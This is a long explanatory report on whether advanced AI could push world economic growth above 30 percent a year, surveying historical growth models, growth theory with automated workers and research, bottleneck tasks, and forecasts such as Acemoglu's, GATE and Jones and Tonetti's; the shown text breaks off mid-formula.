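# Could AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?

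## What explosive growth means and what the growth record shows

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the value of what an economy produces. The usual measure for the world is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything produced in a year. GWP now grows by roughly 3 percent a year. Some researchers think that AI able to do the work of people could raise that rate about tenfold, which they call explosive growth. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold at GWP growth above 30 percent a year.

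At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in 2.6 years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. Growth that takes a century at today's pace would then take a little over eleven years.

Davidson, the researcher Carl Shulman and members of the research group Epoch AI think explosive growth is plausible. Their main argument is that an economy whose workers are machines can expand its workforce as fast as it can build more machines. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, Charles Jones of Stanford and other economists expect much slower growth, at least for decades. Their reasons include the tasks that machines will not soon take over and how slowly institutions adopt anything new. Both groups cite the historical record but interpret it differently.

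Economists model production as a process that turns inputs, chiefly labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment), into output. An input is accumulable if its stock grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable because firms invest part of each year's output in more machines. Human labour in rich countries no longer is, because higher incomes there do not lead people to have more children. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital, and economists use it to measure technology and efficiency. They added technology to their models in the 1950s because more workers and factories could not account for industrial growth. The same amount of labour and capital produced more in 1950 than in 1870.

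Technology also differs from the other inputs because any number of people can use it at once. Every workshop in the world can use the same drill design, though only one can use a given drill at a time. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020) illustrates the consequences with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four stocks. Twice the workers, machines and skills produce twice the output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Twice the technology doubles output again, to four. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest, so each stock rises from two units to six. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the previous generation. This acceleration disappears if technology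 stands still or improves at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size.

### Two growth records

The richest countries have not had explosive growth in the last 150 years. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only large interruption. Davidson found no sign that growth had accelerated since 1900, and if anything it had slowed by the time he wrote.

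Growth in gross world product has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. In the series that Davidson and Roodman used, it first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred. Simply extrapolating this pattern gives growth of 30 percent a year within decades.

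The two records conflict partly because they measure different things. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population, which the 2 percent figure leaves out. But long-run growth in income per person in Britain, France and the United States also sped up before it became steady, so the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the conflict. Davidson gave the steady record more weight in near-term forecasts because its data are newer and better, and gave the long record increasing weight in forecasts further out.

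### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that growth has been steady most of the time and has changed speed only at rare transitions. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two models to world product over two million years. One adds four exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, combines three and has an extra parameter that lets each transition between curves be sudden or gradual.

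| Mode | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, three curves combined |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's preferred version, farming displaced hunting abruptly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry grew alongside farming, and that transition took centuries. Hanson then estimated that another transition with a comparable jump in speed would cut the economy's doubling time to between one and three weeks. In a later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he widened that range to between a week and a month, named machine intelligence as the most likely cause, and gave 2075 as one possible date.

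The extrapolation rests on two or three past transitions, which is very little evidence. Hanson tested it by fitting his models only to data up to 1900 and comparing their projections for 2000 with actual growth. The four-curve version implied that world product would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he preferred implied 22-fold. His preferred version also placed the full arrival of the industrial mode around 2020, with the doubling time shrinking towards six years, but by Roodman's figures world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

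### Roodman's model

Roodman did without separate modes. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and one equation covers all of history:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate of GWP, y is its level, and s and B are constants that he estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential and its rate never changes. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and the solution of the equation is

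y = [B × s × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

where t is the year and T is a fixed date at which output becomes infinite. When B equals one the curve is a hyperbola, and people use "hyperbolic growth" loosely for the whole family. In an online exchange with Ben Garfinkel, a critic of such models, Roodman gave his estimate of B for the period since 10,000 BCE as about 0.55.

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions keep economic growth from following a smooth curve, and each shock alters the growth that comes after it. Roodman used stochastic calculus to include such shocks in his model. He ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE onwards, and actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite GWP only a possibility. Instead, starting from the GWP of 2019, the fitted model put the chance of avoiding an explosion at one in 10^69 and the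 median explosion date at 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), keeps the median at 2047. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson found that the model gives an even chance of explosive growth, meaning a rate of 30 percent, by 2043.

Roodman does not think output can become infinite, if only because inventions take time to spread. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion ended in a collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest.

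The model fits recent data poorly. With B at 0.55 and an end date of 2047, the smooth curve implies growth of about 2 percent in 1960, nearly 7 percent in 2019 and 9 percent in 2026. Growth should therefore have quadrupled since 1960, but it is now about 3 percent. Roodman's own test shows the same failure. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared the next observation with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predicted range, while all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, its errors would be high or low at random, so both the earlier run of high observations and the recent run of low ones count against it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar shortfall over the last half-century, using a different set of estimates.

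An older forecast has fared worse. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. They named Friday 13 November as the day, evidently as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The fall in population growth is also the leading explanation for steady growth. Davidson argues that for most of history, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 in the leading economies, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Output could still pay for machines and research, but higher output no longer increased the number of people who could have ideas. Each gain in technology also took more research than the last, so although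 the number of researchers kept rising exponentially, income per person grew only at a constant rate.

The dates fit reasonably well. Acceleration in the frontier countries ended soon after their birth rates fell, and for the world as a whole it ended nearer the 1968 peak in population growth. On this account, the same mechanism explains both the long acceleration and its end in the last century, when higher output stopped producing faster population growth. Davidson thinks AI could matter so much because machines that do research, and can be made with the proceeds of research, would restore the feedback from output to research. The same reasoning implies that without such machines, a shrinking supply of new researchers would slow growth below 2 percent.

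All of this assumes that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, which Ben Garfinkel (2020) disputes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he could not find good evidence of a long period of hyperbolic growth before it. A single step from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well, and one past step is a weaker reason to expect another than a long acceleration would be.

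His case depends heavily on the poor quality of the ancient figures. Roodman's starting value for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is an estimate of four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Garfinkel traced the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE in economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 paper to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures many of these studies use, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

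Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the data between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to be strong evidence, because an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration. But he argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a smooth climb describes that period well. He also objected that a model with several separate growth rates has more free parameters and ought to fit better for that reason alone. Roodman conceded that growth may have come in episodes, and that all of them may be over. He added that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, while any B above zero is enough for acceleration.

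The long record shows that growth rates have changed enormously at least once, so a century and a half of steady growth cannot rule out another change. But the record does not establish when another change would happen. The dates that Hanson and Roodman derived from it depend on modelling choices that the ancient data are too poor to settle.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in modern data. He built a model in which information capital, meaning computers and software, improves rapidly while labour does not. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, production shifts towards information capital, its share of income approaches 100 percent, and growth accelerates even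 though the technology improves at a constant rate. If it is below one, labour remains essential and limits growth however good computers become. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labour force and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the chart's scale after about 70 years.

He used the model to derive six signs to look for in US data and added a seventh on the consumer side. He defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent.

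| Sign of approaching acceleration | US data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with fast-rising productivity | Slight shift the other way, costing about 0.1 points of growth a year | Negative | None |
| Productivity growth rises | Average 1.3 percent a year, 1949–2014, drifting down | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
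| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Decline slowed from 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2000–2012 | Negative | None |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Intellectual property, including software, up from 2.8 to 6.4 percent, 1960–2012; computing equipment down since 1990 | Positive | More than a century away |
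| Wage growth rises | 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s, 1.1 percent in 2000–2013 | Negative | None |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he repeated this conclusion in the version he published in 2021. It is a sound description of the economy up to the early 2010s, but his projected dates are less reliable. They assume that recent trends will continue at a constant pace, and a model of runaway growth gives little reason to expect its indicators to do so. Data from 1960 to 2012 also cannot show the effect of a machine that takes over kinds of work no machine could do before, because such a machine would change the elasticity of substitution.

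At least one of the signs, the ratio of capital to output, is also ambiguous. Capital might accumulate at first, but once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital should produce more and the ratio would fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a running update of Nordhaus's exercise, leaves this ratio out. In July 2026 the lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence". The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the weight of software and research in the capital stock. Both had been rising for years, and the lab's method compares current values with a trend frozen at its 2010 level, so a series can receive the top rating just by continuing to rise as before.

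### What the current figures can reveal

The US economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026). That is fast for a rich country, though output would still take more than 16 years to double at that rate. A single quarter is also a poor guide, since growth was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. Much of the third-quarter growth came from building AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not its models later make anyone more productive. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, in the first estimate for the quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent.

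Productivity has moved less. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that growth in output per hour showed no break from recent levels. Fortune (2026) reported that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had estimated a 2.7 percent gain for 2025, against an average of 1.4 percent over the preceding decade, and saw it as the start of an AI take-off. A 2.7 percent gain would be good news in an ordinary decade, but it is not far above the historical rate of 2 percent.

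The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that capital's share of income was still rising along its historical trend, which is consistent with Nordhaus's test. But Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income, including depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed, and so overstated the return on capital. Even by that broad measure, capital's share was only about 40 percent in 2013, half the level at which growth in his simulation exceeds 20 percent a year.

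Output, productivity and wages can only confirm an acceleration that is already under way, but interest rates and investment could in principle change before it starts. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. The Stanford lab found that real interest rates were elevated, but not far outside their usual range. Investment gives a stronger signal. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend about double that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculated that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This figure reflects investors' expectations, which have been wrong about new technologies before.

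Explosive growth might also appear in the national accounts with very little warning. Christiano sketched a case in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. At one percent of output, this sector would add between 0.4 and one percentage point to annual growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary quarterly swings. Three to eight years later, it would make up a tenth of output and add around five points or more.

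## The theory of growth when machines can replace workers

In his 2021 report, Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can, at lower cost. Investors could then add workers by building robots, and higher output could again lead to more labour. This would restore the feedback from output to research that ended around 1880, with machines taking the place of a growing population, so Davidson expects growth to accelerate again.

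Models designed to explain the steady growth of the past century give a similar result. In these models, investment in machines cannot sustain growth on its own, because machines need people to use them. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making laptops after everyone has as many as they can use. AI that replaced both the laptop and its user would remove that limit.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at more than one third if such robots arrive, and at more than 10 percent this century overall. His best guess for the century was higher, at about 30 percent, based mainly on three judgements. He gave a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI would be able to do any remote job as well as a top professional, an 80 percent chance that such AI would strongly tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The last two together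 give a 60 percent chance of explosive growth once the AI exists.

He added that on another day he might have put his overall figure as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that 45 percent by 2080 now looks low. The 60 percent depends on growth theory, so better AI alone does not make it more or less credible.

### When growth accelerates

Suppose machines can do every job. A simple model of output is then

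Y = A × K^(1−θ)

where Y is output, A is technology, and K is the stock of everything that investment can increase, including machine workers. θ (theta) is the share of production that depends on fixed inputs such as land. If θ is 0.1, doubling K without improving technology raises output by 87 percent.

Research improves technology. The returns to research, r, are the percentage gain in technology from one percent more cumulative research effort. If K doubles, and the total amount of research ever done doubles too, output rises by a factor of

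2^(1−θ) × 2^r = 2^(1−θ+r)

When r is larger than θ, this factor is more than two. Output has then grown faster than the stock of machines, so the economy can invest more per machine, and the next doubling takes less time. When r is smaller than θ, each doubling takes longer than the last. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same condition from a standard model of research and growth.

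The usual source for r is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. Their estimate for the US economy implies an r of about 0.32, so doubling technology takes nearly nine times as much cumulative research.

Growth can accelerate in this model only if θ, the share of production due to inputs that cannot be accumulated, is below about 0.32. This threshold already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Human labour cannot be accumulated and earns about 60 percent of income, so θ is now at least 0.6, which is too high. If machines could do all the work, θ would include only land and other natural resources. Davidson sets it at 0.1 in one of his tests, well below the threshold.

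But growth can accelerate very slowly. With r at 0.32 and θ at 0.1, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy as in Roodman's equation, but with B at about 0.18 instead of the 0.55 he estimated from history. Ignoring the wear on machines, growth would take about 165 years to reach 30 percent a year if it started at 3 percent, and less than 20 years if it started at 15 percent. Explosive growth this century would therefore need either higher returns to research or a large jump in growth when machines first replace workers.

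### Research on AI itself

The economy-wide figure averages over very different fields. The numbers Davidson took from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for computer hardware. For AI software, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

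These estimates must exceed a higher threshold. Chan and colleagues ask whether AI could accelerate its own progress through better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips. With every physical input fixed, θ equals one, so progress accelerates only if r is above one. Software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training roughly every 4.5 months. If r stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, each further doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

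The evidence for these values is thin. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent range extends below one, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors on published papers. Their data also come from years when AI companies were adding chips rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to software may have depended on hardware, which would make r look too high. But most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low.

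Experiments are another possible limit. Researchers test ideas by training models, and if useful tests have to grow along with the largest models, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion in that case, but nobody has established whether experiments must grow this way. Experiments also take time, and a large training run can take three months or more.

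Treating better software as extra researchers also has a problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore distinguishes efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from capability, which lets AI do new kinds of work.

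Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate of whether AI progress can already accelerate without more chips or people. They calculated that this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity from AI, which is probably an overestimate, and even that equals only about 9 percent per point since early 2025. The effect per point has been growing, so the threshold may not be far off.

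Crossing that threshold would not guarantee explosive growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, and more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

### How fast machines could multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three possible drivers of explosive growth. One is the feedback through research. Another requires no new technology, because an economy that can make workers cheaply can grow just by making more of them. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

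cost per machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost at $15,000 by combining the price of AI chips in 2023 with a best guess of how much computation a human brain performs, 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the economy would need to invest about 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

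The result depends heavily on how much computation is needed to match the human brain. If it takes 10^16 operations a second, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would reduce that cost, and the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot costs about $100,000. Adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the required investment to 83 percent of output, unless robots became much cheaper or each did the work of several people. The calculation is therefore more convincing for office work than for construction or farming.

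In interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2024, Shulman asked how quickly robots, factories and power supplies could build copies of themselves. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour, so physics does not require skilled work to be expensive. Living things also show that complex systems can copy themselves quickly. Shulman thinks it plausible that industry could double in a year or less once machines do all the labour, while explosive growth requires a doubling only every 2.6 years.

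Economists often reply that computers have barely changed the growth rate. Shulman answers that computers have replaced only a small part of human work, so their record is weak evidence about machines that could replace all of it. He thinks much of his disagreement with economists is about whether such machines will exist. He makes a good physical argument that the economy could double quickly. The argument is weaker on whether mines, chip plants and power grids could all expand at the same pace, and any one of them could hold back the rest.

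Land, energy and the laws of physics will eventually limit growth, but a high enough limit would still allow years of rapid growth. If output could rise a thousandfold, it could grow by 30 percent a year for 26 years. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. Davidson adds that even if technology stopped improving, a fully automated economy could keep growing quickly by building more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu still count land and energy among their reasons for caution, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

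### Bottleneck tasks

Everything so far assumes that machines can do every task. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines what happens if they cannot. In its model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is below one), so every task is essential and any task that improves slowly limits total output.

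As machines take over some work, the remaining work makes up more of the economy and determines how fast it grows. In farming, for example, machines made food abundant, so people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and further gains in farm productivity now add little to total output. Davidson uses this mechanism to explain why a century of automation has not raised the growth rate.

A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and machines multiply the output of tasks that make up a share a of the economy by a factor of x. If nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

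1 / (a/x + 1 − a)

As x becomes unlimited, this approaches 1/(1 − a).

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | Total output | Yearly growth if spread over 10 years | Yearly growth if spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 percent higher | 0.2 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 50 percent | Twofold | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| 90 percent | Tenfold | 26 percent | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | Hundredfold | 58 percent | 17 percent |

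These are level effects, so the extra growth ends when the automation does. Even if output from 90 percent of the economy became unlimited in only ten years, growth would stay below the 30 percent threshold.

The third driver that Erdil and Besiroglu propose is a burst of automation of this kind, but they calculate a much larger effect because they assume that the people and equipment freed by automation move into the remaining tasks. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks, the other 10 percent receive ten times as many workers and tools, and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Over ten years, that is growth of 58 percent a year.

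The realistic gain depends partly on whether people can change jobs that quickly, and a truck driver cannot become a surgeon in a year. It also depends on having enough machines to make the automated tasks nearly free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. They consider this driver the least robust of the three.

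Davidson accepts that a few essential tasks could prevent explosive growth, but he doubts that they necessarily would. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth in the Aghion model is steady, much as it has been. If the fraction keeps rising, growth can accelerate even though some tasks always remain. Firms can also redesign their work to avoid tasks that machines do badly. Davidson notes that the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and none has yet permanently stopped productivity growth. That is reassuring about the long run, but people overcame past obstacles while the economy was growing at about 2 percent a year, and at 30 percent they would have far less time to overcome each one.

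### The assumptions that separate the models

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek survey models whose results range from a moderate rise in growth to infinite output in finite time. The models differ in how easily capital can replace labour, how many tasks machines can take over, and whether automation extends to research. Davidson works through several of the same cases, and the table applies his conditions with r = 0.32 and θ = 0.1.

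| Where machines can replace people | Condition for lasting acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither production nor research | One discovery makes the next much easier | No acceleration |
| Production only | No fixed inputs | Faster growth, but no lasting acceleration |
| Research only | r above one | No lasting acceleration |
| Both | r above θ | Growth keeps accelerating |

Automating production alone could still raise growth greatly. With θ at 0.1, output eventually grows ten times as fast as technology, so technology that improved by 1 percent a year would support growth of 10 percent. Using a related model in 2001, Hanson calculated that replacing workers with computers would raise growth from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, assuming computer performance kept doubling every two years.

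Automating research alone would probably raise growth much less, because the need for human workers in production would still limit output. Davidson replies that automated researchers would also work on automating production, which would move the economy from the third row of the table to the fourth. How long that would take depends on how quickly robots and factories can be built and physical experiments can be run, and these models mostly leave out such delays.

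Existing data support the economists who expect bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, all below one. But these estimates have the same weakness as Nordhaus's tests, because they come from data on machines that needed people to run them.

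## Forecasts from models fitted to data

Growth theory can describe the conditions for explosive growth, but estimating how close the economy is to meeting them requires data. Economists' estimates vary widely. One forecast is that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade, and another is that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

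Acemoglu (2025) made the lowest of the well-known forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimating that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI affects (4.6 percent) by the average cost saving on those tasks (14.4 percent).

Hulten's theorem justifies the multiplication. Suppose a firm spends $46 of every $1,000 on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 14.4 percent cheaper. The firm saves $6.62 per $1,000, or 0.66 percent of its costs. According to the theorem, the same calculation works for a whole economy if markets are competitive, because prices then reflect what the freed workers and equipment can produce elsewhere. The calculation is exact only for small changes, because large savings change each task's share of the economy.

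MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* splits Acemoglu's two numbers into four. It compares them with the inputs that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same formula in 2024. Aghion also co-authored the bottleneck model in the previous section.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy made up of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
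| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's total comes to about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take on. The first two inputs imply that AI affects 30 percent of the economy in Aghion and Bunel's version and 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's. The size of the saving matters much less, because even if AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6 percent over the decade.

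Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is simple to measure. Other work depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this, he lowered the estimate to below 0.53 percent.

The formula counts savings on a fixed list of tasks. It leaves out AI that learns to do new kinds of work, and faster research that improves technology elsewhere. It also cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. With the first three inputs at 100 percent and labour's share at 57 percent, TFP would rise by 57 percent in ten years, or about 4.6 percent a year. Acemoglu's result is therefore evidence about AI as a cost-saving tool over one decade, and does not test Davidson's claim about machines that can replace workers altogether.

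### GATE

*GATE* (2025) gives the technical details of Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which the amount of automation depends on how much the world invests in AI.

In each period, a hypothetical planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The AI budget pays for chips, data centres and research, which increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in software). Training models with more effective compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and using more to run the trained models adds "digital workers" to those tasks. People, digital workers and ordinary capital then produce the next period's output, part of which the planner reinvests in AI. The planner chooses the split that gives people the most consumption over time.

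Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and that it passes 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent of them. They had expected bottleneck tasks to hold growth back for longer, since their default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

The arithmetic in the previous section helps explain the result. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks nearly free roughly doubles output if the people and equipment this frees move to the other 70 percent. If the doubling takes four years, growth averages 19 percent a year, so GATE's high growth rates depend on automation happening very quickly.

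Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic with three assumptions. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. Investors think there is an even chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three changes, when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, the economy still grew 12 percent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth became explosive only around full automation.

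The default version matches current conditions poorly. In it, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and some 65 times the total capital spending of the five largest US technology firms that year. The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that income would go to AI under full automation. Adding the first two pessimistic changes lowers AI investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

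Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations, including expected regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism among investors, but could not say which matters most. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, while accepting that investors may be considering something the model omits. Either way, GATE is a poor guide to when automation will happen, because investment on that scale brings automation forward by years. Its estimate of how much growth a given amount of automation would produce is more useful, though that also depends on the pace of automation.

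The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of chips and software but criticised the fixed relationship between human and AI work. An AI system that now does routine tasks for an experienced lawyer might later supervise or replace the lawyer. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if the elasticity varied over time or across the economy. He also wanted more discussion of the new tasks people might do as AI takes over old ones.

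GATE does not distinguish between manual and mental work either, so a task that needs a robot is no harder to automate than one that needs only a computer. Other simplifications make its forecasts too low. In the model, for instance, technology outside AI never improves, and AI cannot rapidly improve its own software without a boom in the whole economy.

### Jones and Tonetti

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti instead fitted their model to the history of automation. The results here come from the March 2026 draft of their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, in which they warned that the numbers might change. They published a newer version in November.

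They first estimated how much work machines had already taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks in each of several US industries and judge how far firms had automated each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people switched to machines each year.

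Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on output, productivity and incomes. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Firms gain little when they first automate a task, because they switch when the machine costs about the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth.

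The reliance on ChatGPT is a serious weakness. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results.

They call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, lower than in GATE, so that the slowest tasks hold output back more. As evidence for this choice, they point to the share of US business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. This share would be expected to fall, as food's has, if other tasks limit what people can do with more computing power.

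The choice of elasticity greatly affects the result. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would happen if machines with unlimited productivity did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent with 0.5, and it would more than triple with 0.75.

The simulations add the feedback from output to research, and machines gradually take over tasks in both. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant.

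In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the historical US rate, and approaches 10 percent by 2040. As in Roodman's model, income becomes infinite, here shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gave a higher growth figure for 2040, 13 percent.

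Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the overall strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). In the case where human tasks become ever rarer but never quite disappear, it is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

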